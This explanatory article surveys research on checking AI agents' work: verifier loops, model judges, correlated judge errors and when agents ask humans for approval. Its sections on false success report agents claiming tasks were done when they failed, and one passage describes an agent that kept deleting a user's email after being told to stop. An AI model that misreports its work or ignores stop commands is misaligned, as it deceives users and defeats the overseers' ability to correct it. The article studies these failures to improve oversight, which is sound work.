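The repaired errors were mostly formulas that LibreOffice evaluated differently than Opus had assumed, outdated stored values, and formatting problems that appeared only after recalculation. A formula that adds up the wrong column would recalculate without an error, so the verifier could catch it only by understanding the request. Mistakes like this may explain many of the 32 missed errors, but Dastidar has not yet classified them. At the current repair rate, catching all 32 would save 24 more tasks, or 6 points. Repairing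 every error the verifier already catches would save only two.

In another run, Opus checked its own workbooks in place of the small model, and the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to justify cells it has just written. This fits the finding that models are poor at judging their own work, but a difference of four tasks in a single run is weak evidence. The small model hadn't written the workbooks, but it also had special training, so either difference from Opus could explain the result. To separate them, Dastidar would have to test a large general model that hadn't written the workbooks.

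The paper reports that 26 tasks went through a second round after the agent changed its output, which is hard to reconcile with the table because the verifier flagged only eight. The agent may have made some changes without a flag, in which case the count of six repairs may not cover everything the loop did.

The company estimates that a call to the small model costs about a tenth as much as the same call to a large one. Dastidar did not measure how much time the loop adds.

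### A check that works on any task

Leni's verifier works only on spreadsheets. Yang and colleagues tested a more general check on 108 long desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, using Claude Opus 4.8. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's account of its work. In one example, a file in the Downloads folder contained all 14 events the agent was supposed to import, but the calendar contained only eight, so the checker rejected the result.

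In its final verdicts, the checker rejected 8 of 76 faulty results (anything short of a perfect score) and 1 of 29 correct ones. These figures somewhat understate how much it caught, because it had sent 28 tasks back at least once, and the six of those that ended up correct count as correct results. Without the checker, the share of perfect results fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, or about four tasks.

The checker is good at finding files that are missing, unsaved or in the wrong place. It mostly misses wrong values, because it reads the same sources as the agent and tends to interpret them the same way. Yang and colleagues judged that a check for missing or misplaced output could have caught only 14 of the 68 faulty results that the checker accepted. Inspecting the saved file independently is therefore not enough if the agent and the checker both misread the instruction.

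### Checking the premise of a question

Some of Leni's tasks have no result to recalculate. If a user asks how to apply an accounting method that doesn't exist, the agent may explain it in detail. Before Leni answers, its small model splits such a question into claims and classifies each as valid, unrecognizable, or real but misapplied. If a claim looks invented, the larger model has to say so and suggest what the user may have meant.

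Dastidar tested this on 100 professional questions with invented premises. Leni correctly rejected 98% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97% with Opus 4.6, compared with 91% and 87% for the models alone. When a general model replaced the small one in the check, Leni's rate fell by 4 to 5 points.

A system that rejected every question would score 100% on this test. Dastidar therefore also gave the agent 100 difficult questions with valid premises, and it rejected none. The true rate of wrong rejections could still be up to 3.6%, and it might be higher for valid questions that look like trick questions, which the control didn't include. Other models graded the original test, so its scores are less certain than those from the cell-by-cell comparison of spreadsheets.

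The premise check uses knowledge the model already has and doesn't observe the environment. Rethinking can help here because the model might not apply that knowledge unless the harness prompts it to. The check can't establish that an unfamiliar method doesn't exist, but a search of accounting standards might.

### Why structural design gained so much more

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from external checks. The system designs beams, trusses and frames that must comply with Chinese building codes. A language model, mainly DeepSeek V4, proposes the dimensions and materials. A finite-element program then divides the structure into small elements to calculate how far it bends and how much stress it bears under load. Ordinary software compares the results with the legal limits. For example,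 a beam resting on two supports may bend by at most 1/250 of its length.

If a design breaks a rule, the model receives the actual value, the limit, the size of the excess and the direction in which to change the design. For example, the feedback might be that a beam bends 21% too far and should be deeper or made of a stronger material. The model then revises the design and the program analyzes it again, for up to ten rounds. Once a design complies, a second loop is designed to improve its overall quality.

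Across 44 test cases, the share of runs that ended with a compliant design rose from 56.8% without the loops to 98.6% with them. A single agent with all the tools but no loops reached the same 56.8% as a single prompt with no tools. On nine of the cases, removing only the repair loop reduced compliance from 100% to 71.1%. In a small test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of DeepSeek, all 15 runs complied.

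The formula for $p'$ helps explain why this gain is about 42 points and the spreadsheet loop's is only 1.5. In the spreadsheet study, about 10% of the workbooks were wrong before correction, and the loop repaired 15% of those. In the structural study, 43% of the designs were non-compliant without the loops, and the loops appear, from the published rates, to have repaired about 97% of those.

The high repair rate has several causes. The same building-code check guides the agent and defines success, so it catches every design that would count as a failure. Leni's verifier, by contrast, judges whether a workbook fits the request, and the benchmark then grades the workbook against a separate answer file. The structural agent also gets up to ten repair rounds instead of two, with precise feedback each time. The test cases deliberately included designs with undersized parts, which the agent could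 often repair by enlarging them.

A compliant design can still be wrong, because the analysis can't detect that the model misread the length of a beam. The system therefore first shows the user a drawing and asks them to confirm the dimensions, supports and loads. The analysis program also has to be correct. Luo and colleagues compared it with exact solutions and with a separate engineering program, and the errors were below 1% for the simple beams and within 2% to 3% for the other structures. The loops required two to three times as much computing, but a complete design still took only about two minutes of processing.

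### Letting the agent decline

Even with the loops, about six of the 440 structural runs ended without a compliant design. All of them involved frames whose basic layout was unsuitable, which the agent could not fix by resizing their parts. The system marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations, so an engineer would know not to build them.

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose giving every agent a way to stop when its work keeps failing checks. The design checks the agent's work at three levels: the individual step, the combination of steps and the final answer. At each level, code first applies simple checks that need no model call, such as whether the answer to a "who" question is a person or organization. A second model can then judge what code can't decide. If the work fails, the agent gets a limited number of retries. When these run out, it declines to answer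 and reports which level failed and what evidence the check examined.

A program that uses the agent can then tell an accepted answer from a failure. For example, if an agent is repairing software and its second edit can't be applied, the program can keep the first edit and pass the second to a person. An ordinary agent that runs out of steps may leave only a long transcript.

Afoud and Wu tested part of the design on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using five questions that each required four linked facts. The plain agent answered none of them in ten runs. It either reached the limit of 12 steps or, without a limit, kept calling the same tool until the provider cut it off. The version with checks answered correctly in eight runs and declined to answer in two. The second run of each question exactly repeated the first, so in effect it answered four of the five questions.

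The checked version also refused to execute the same tool call twice. This rule alone might have prevented the endless repetition, so the pilot doesn't show how much the checks themselves contributed. The checks took little compute, though, since ordinary code accounted for eight of the nine successful corrections across all versions. The code missed an answer that consisted only of a placeholder, which the judging model caught, but Afoud and Wu later found that three lines of code could also catch this error.

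Another version, which made a plan before starting, answered correctly in only one run out of ten. One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then named the wrong navigator and, in the next step, returned James Cook. Every step returned a name of the expected type that appeared in the retrieved text, so every check passed. The pilot left out the check on how the steps fit together, which could have detected that the third step needed a region but had received a person.

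## Can another model judge the work when there is no test?

Code can check whether a beam bends too far or whether a calendar contains 14 events, but nobody can write a test in advance for everything a customer might ask a support agent to do. Developers often use a language model instead, called a model judge, which reads an agent's work and accepts or rejects it.

The judge usually gets the user's request and a transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It may also get a list of criteria or a description of the expected outcome. With a simple prompt, the judge outputs a yes or no for whether the agent completed the task, along with a confidence between 0 and 1.

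A transcript can differ from the environment state. If a refund tool wrongly reports success, the judge reads the same false report as the agent did. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, notes that a judge confined to a fixed transcript can't fetch missing evidence, such as the contents of a workspace or a live web page. In principle, such a judge can still catch some false successes, in which the agent reports a task as done although the state shows otherwise. For example, the transcript may show that the agent announced a refund without ever calling the refund tool.

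### How common is false success?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and a program compares the final state with the correct one. Of these runs, 1,730 failed that comparison. Advani counted a failure as false success if the agent's last message contained a phrase like "has been processed" and no admission of a problem.

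| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

False successes totaled 616, or about 6% of all runs. The last message in another 21% of the failures was ambiguous because it matched both kinds of phrase or neither. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample that excluded the ambiguous cases.

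In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state, so when an agent claims to have fixed a phone's connection, the customer can look at the phone. This may be why false success was so rare there, but telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

The models also differed widely. False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

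Advani found an even higher share in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 75.8% had recorded success. The same agents recorded success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false. They ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and current models would presumably fail much less often. The figures exclude runs that ended without a record and two agent designs that never recorded a failure.

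### How well do judges detect it?

Advani gave about 300 of the customer-service runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Across five prompts, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 65%. AUROC here measures how well a judge tells false successes from real ones, and guessing would score 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 64%, after Advani removed the agent's last message. With the full transcript, it scored 58%. Removing the message improved the scores of four of the five judges, which supports Advani's explanation that the judges took the agent's confident language as evidence of completion. Giving Claude a checklist for verifying the tool calls and their results made no difference. Adding the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised its score from 58% to 63%.

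It is surprising that the specification didn't help more, since with it the judge mainly had to compare two lists of actions. Part of the reason may be that the judges read shortened transcripts. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters for the classifiers described below, and if the judges read the same versions, they were missing some of the evidence.

Advani also reports that judges scored no better than 54% on AppWorld. This is weak evidence of how well judges work, because every run in that test had failed. Half of the agents had recorded success and half had recorded failure, but the judge was asked whether the agent completed its task, so the right answer was always no. A judge that answered no every time with the same confidence would be right about every run but score 50%.

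### A simple classifier as a first filter

A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. It counts words and pairs of neighboring words in the transcript, gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and combines the counts using a series of small decision trees. Advani trained it on runs with known outcomes. On tasks not in its training data, it had an AUROC of about 83%. It takes about 1 millisecond per run, while a call to a model judge takes about 4 seconds.

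Such a classifier could choose which runs a person should review. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

However, this comparison is unfair to the judge because the two were tested on very different sets of runs. False successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. These shares can be calculated by multiplying the share of runs flagged by the share of flags that were right, then dividing by the share of false successes found: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 for the judge. If 45 of 100 runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that can flag only ten runs will find no more than 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so 83% against 64% is the better comparison, and the classifier is still clearly better. Combining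 the two raised the AUROC by only about two points.

Half of the classifier's flags were wrong at the 10% setting, so it can't replace a check of the state. It also transfers poorly between domains. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored 65% to 71%. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simpler version back up to 79% to 83%.

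A more basic worry is that the classifier learned the phrases in the last message that defined false successes, instead of signs of failure. Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, and the AUROC barely changed. Leaving out the last message also made little difference. But in at least the first of these tests, the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

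The classifier also needs ground truth. Someone has to establish what really happened in hundreds of past runs before it can learn to flag new runs that resemble the failures. Its 95% score on AppWorld is of little practical use because there it only predicts whether the agent recorded success or failure, which a monitor could read from the database.

### Judges with better evidence

Advani's judges are no longer current, and they only read text. Other studies from 2026 found that judges do much better when they have more evidence and a more careful procedure.

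Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges agents that use a web browser. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone. If it had already read the agent's work, it might adapt the criteria to what the agent did.
2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion.
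3. It scores the criteria, and where a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot counts.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Outside annotators labeled 106 runs, which Rosset and colleagues used to compare the verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

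| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

A newer model made the earlier judges stricter, but the verifier's procedure accounts for much of the remaining difference. The verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. When annotators read its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because they had overlooked something. Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier using a second set of runs, on which it accepted 1% of failures, so 8% is the better estimate of how often it accepts a failure.

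The verifier accepted only 8% of the failed runs, but those made up over a third of the runs it accepted, because only about one in six of the 106 runs had succeeded. It also rejected 31% of the successful runs, which matters if a rejection triggers an automatic correction. By the formula for a verification loop, a catch rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 31% help only if the agent is right less than about 75% of the time, assuming that it is as likely to repair wrong work as to damage correct work. If the agent is right more often than that, a rejection should lead to another check before anything changes.

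The Universal Verifier examines screenshots from the run but can't investigate further. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can. Its 516 runs cover web research, file and database work, and office documents. For the files, databases and documents, the researchers repeated the agent's actions in a fresh environment to recreate the final state. The judge could then open the files or query the database before deciding.

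The judges' scores are F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that had succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. A judge that accepted everything would score 67% if half of the runs had succeeded. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1%.

Tools helped most with office documents, where GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations, and least with databases, where it gained 2. Allowing more rounds of tool use improved the judge's verdicts, but longer reasoning didn't reliably do so, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning can't supply missing information. Access to the state isn't always enough, however, since the independent checker for desktop tasks also had access to the machine and still accepted most faulty results.

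If a company can't recreate the state, a model can try to infer it. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni et al., 2026) describes this approach at PayPal. One model infers from the transcript what the account records should now contain, and a judge compares this with a written description of the expected result. The judge agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. However, the first model updates the inferred records whenever a tool's reply indicates success, so a false confirmation would introduce an error into them. The test couldn't reveal this problem because language models also simulated the tools, and there was no real database to check their replies against.

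### Can a model judge its own work?

When the same model serves as agent and judge, how the harness presents the work can affect the judgment. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models assess actions from four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the action appeared in the conversation as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect. A harness that uses one model for both jobs should therefore start a new conversation for the review.

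Many researchers have also reported that judges favor their own answers over other models' answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this effect has another cause. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often preferred that one too. Once they accounted for this, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency among newer judges to favor models from their own family.

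### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Anyone who uses a judge needs to know how often it is right, which normally requires runs with known outcomes. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate accuracy without known outcomes, using the pattern of agreement among several judges.

Suppose that judges A, B and C have each accepted or rejected the same runs, and nobody knows which runs succeeded. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. In a simplified version of the method, each judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_A$ and $p_B$, they agree with probability

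$$p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

Let $x = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 then gives the product of the two judges' values:

$$x_A x_B = 0.48, \qquad x_A x_C = 0.32, \qquad x_B x_C = 0.24.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $x_A^2 = 0.64$, so $x_A$ is 0.8 and judge A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

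The agreement rates would be identical if the judges were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the method has to assume that most judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the solution that fits the majority vote. The method also needs at least three judges, since two provide only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two models to classify code comments, so it started from 400 human labels.

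The full method accounts for judges who recognize good work better than bad work. It starts by guessing the right answers and estimates each judge's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to weight the votes and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose a confident closing message fools all three judges on 15 of every 100 runs, and on the other runs each judge is independently right 95% of the time. Each judge is then right about 81% of the time overall. But any two judges agree on 92% of runs, and because the simplified method counts their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, it would infer that each is right 96% of the time.

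### Do different models make the same mistakes?

They often do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors, which would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if they were identical, averaged 0.39. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information is

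$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For nine judges this comes to about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the correlation was even higher, 0.44, when the models had to pick the better of two answers, a task with more clear-cut solutions. On that task, the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, though identifying the best judge requires an answer key. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote on two of Kohli's four datasets, equally well on one, and better by less than a point on the other.

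*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a legal exam. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

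The obvious remedy is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this helps less than one might hope. If two judges accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between these errors is $\rho$, the chance that both accept a false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

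If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept 1% of them when their errors are independent and 4.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.39. The correlation adds the extra 3.5 percentage points. Using a less correlated judge reduces only that extra amount, while using a more accurate one also reduces the 1%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly by training small classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models coming from different companies.

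Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. For example, a harness could ask two judges, in separate conversations, whether "the customer received a refund" and whether "the customer did not receive a refund". Exactly one statement is true, so if both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both judges accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check catches those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where the judges are consistently wrong.

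Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to the models' written answers on three datasets, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes. For the typical pair, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, depending on the dataset, and contradictions exposed 2% to 11%. They also prove that verdicts alone can't put a useful upper limit on shared errors, because two judges who consistently accept a false claim produce the same record as two who consistently accept a true one.

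Some labeled runs are therefore necessary, even with many judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when labels were limited, using them to adjust every judge's scores usually worked better than using them to pick the few most accurate judges.

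## When should a human be asked?

A person can give an agent information it can't get from the environment or a model judge, such as which of two suppliers the company prefers or whether to pay a disputed invoice. But people are slow and expensive, and they get tired. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide when to involve a person, and that choice determines how much damage an error can do before anyone notices.

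### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who notices an error | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The user, if the request makes the error visible | Before the action | An interruption and a wait at every action |
| Questions when the agent is unsure | The agent first, then the user | Before the action, unless the agent is confidently wrong | Some interruptions, and every error the agent doesn't suspect |
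| Review of a sample or of flagged runs | A reviewer, in the selected runs | Hours or days later | Reviewing time, and the damage done in the meantime |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Whoever is watching | Seconds or minutes after the error | Continuous attention |

Only approval of every action gives a person the chance to stop each error before it happens. But if an agent takes 200 actions and each approval takes 15 seconds, the approvals add 50 minutes, and the agent also has to wait whenever the user is away.

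Reviewing a random sample of an agent's work takes much less time than reviewing all of it, but it finds mistakes later. Suppose an agent handles 200 customer requests a day and makes a certain mistake in 2% of them, and a reviewer reads a random 5% of all requests. On average, the reviewer first sees the mistake after 1,000 requests, or five days, and by then it has affected about 20 customers. At six minutes each, the 50 reviews take five hours. A classifier that selects suspicious runs can find the mistake sooner, but a random sample is better for estimating how common it is.

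When a person monitors an agent, the delay before they intervene depends on how often they look. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside customers were irreversible, so a person who intervenes late can often still repair the damage. The stop command also has to work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her email although she had told it to confirm first, and continued after she told it to stop. A harness can stop an agent without the model's cooperation by cutting off its tools.

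*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of overseeing AI systems already in use. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops with over 250 participants and on 87 papers. Correct answers to check a system against often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never arrive. Organizations lack agreed baselines, so they don't know how large a change should trigger a review. Their logs are scattered across many systems and may contain personal data that they can't legally share.

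Human review is also hard to scale, because people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of what they monitor. Asking users for feedback is not an easy alternative, since one participant expected them to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues leave open how to balance automated and human checks. Their report lists what practitioners and researchers find difficult, so it doesn't show how common or serious each problem is.

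### The rule for asking

Asking makes sense when it prevents more loss than it costs. Let $e$ be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, $L$ the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and $K$ the cost of a question, including the wait. As before, $c$ is the catch rate, here the person's. Without a question, the expected loss is $eL$. With one, the expected cost is $K + e(1-c)L$, because some errors still get through. Asking is therefore cheaper if

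$$ecL > K.$$

(This leaves out the cost of a person rejecting a correct action.)

Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier €200 and can't recover the money if it goes to the wrong account. Asking takes two minutes of an employee's time, worth €1, and the delay costs another €1. If the employee catches every error, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1%. For a supplier whose bank details changed last week, the risk might be 5%. The expected loss is then €10, which is more than the €2 cost of asking, so the agent should ask. For a supplier the company pays every month, with a risk of 0.2%, the expected loss is €0.40 and the agent should pay without asking.

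The rule fails if the agent misjudges $e$. Suppose it puts the risk at 0.2% for every payment, but 5% are wrong. It will never ask, and over 1,000 payments the company will lose €10,000. Asking about every payment would have cost €2,000.

Misjudgments of this size are common, as Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and method. Even if an agent's average confidence matches its success rate, it will ask about every payment if it can't tell which ones are riskier.

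Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to whether the whole task succeeded. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. However, the training needs tasks with known outcomes, and the results come from text games and a simulated web shop.

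When an error would be disastrous, an agent should ask a human even if the error is unlikely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) sets the penalty for letting through an action that should have been blocked at 50 times the penalty for a needless question, so asking is the better choice once the chance of such an action exceeds 2%. Turan had a language model score the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The model could identify hardly any as safe enough to allow without asking, so the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything.

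Reviewers can also disagree about the size of the loss. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one rated 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe.

An agent can often do something other than ask or act. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adds two options, searching for information and making a change that can be undone. It scores each option by its chance of success, minus penalties for the burden of the interaction and the risk of an unauthorized irreversible action. Searching can be the best choice when the missing fact is in a database, but only the user can supply a preference.

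These scores came from copying a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, trying each permitted type of action, and letting the agent finish the task. A small model trained on the results then chose the type of action for the agent. This raised the agent's benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.0575. The gain is modest, and the agents ran on small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

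### Setting the threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a confidence threshold using past cases with known answers. It works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take spoken or written instructions.

In their main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. KnowNo handles this in four steps:

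1. A language model lists four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here."
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

KnowNo sets the threshold using $N$ earlier situations in which someone has marked the right option. For each one, it computes the score $1 - f$, where $f$ is the probability the model gave to the right option. To allow a failure rate of $\epsilon$, KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score $\hat{q}$ at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. The threshold is $1 - \hat{q}$.

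For example, with 99 past cases and a permitted failure rate of 10%, KnowNo takes the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35 keeps both and has to ask, but if it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and can go ahead.

The set of remaining options $C(x)$ then contains the right option $y$ with probability

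$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but then the threshold falls, more options pass, and the robot asks more often.

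In a test in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues aimed for the right plan in 85% of cases. KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, it also reached 87% but asked for help in 86%. The robot completed 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action and the robot sometimes failed to carry it out.

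For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each past sequence by its least confident correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked a question in 92% of the trials, so a person had to be available for nearly all of them.

The guarantee has three conditions that matter for other agents. New situations have to resemble past ones, which may no longer be true after a change of tools or customers. Someone has to mark the right answers in advance, which took about four hours for 400 multi-step examples. The person being asked has to answer correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the person gets one answer in ten wrong, the failure rate can rise by nearly 7 percentage points. The guarantee is also an average, so the robot may do much better than 85% on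 easy requests and much worse on hard ones. A broken microwave and a misplaced apple count as equally bad.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies a related method to language-model agents that use tools. It treats a complete run as one case and sets a threshold that keeps the average risk of a run below a chosen limit. Each action may depend on earlier ones in the same run, but future runs still have to resemble the runs used to set the threshold.

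*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which removes this condition and controls the average risk over a long period. The method adjusts the agent's caution after each observed loss, so an agent that never learns whether its actions caused a loss can't use it.

### What users and agents do

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. But 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

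Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's stretches of work, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The company interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Experienced users may also have harder tasks that need more correction. In addition, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

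People seem to be less involved where errors are more likely. Among outside customers' agents, a human was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. A Claude model made these estimates, and it tended to report human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

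Other tests suggest that agents ask too rarely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks that lacked necessary information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. For software tasks, however, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often stopped improving or got worse as agents asked more questions, partly because users can't answer everything an agent might ask.

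### Do people read what they approve?

Frequent requests may train people to approve without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's proposal too much. It can affect even the first request of the day, whereas fatigue builds up.

To measure how well people catch errors, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

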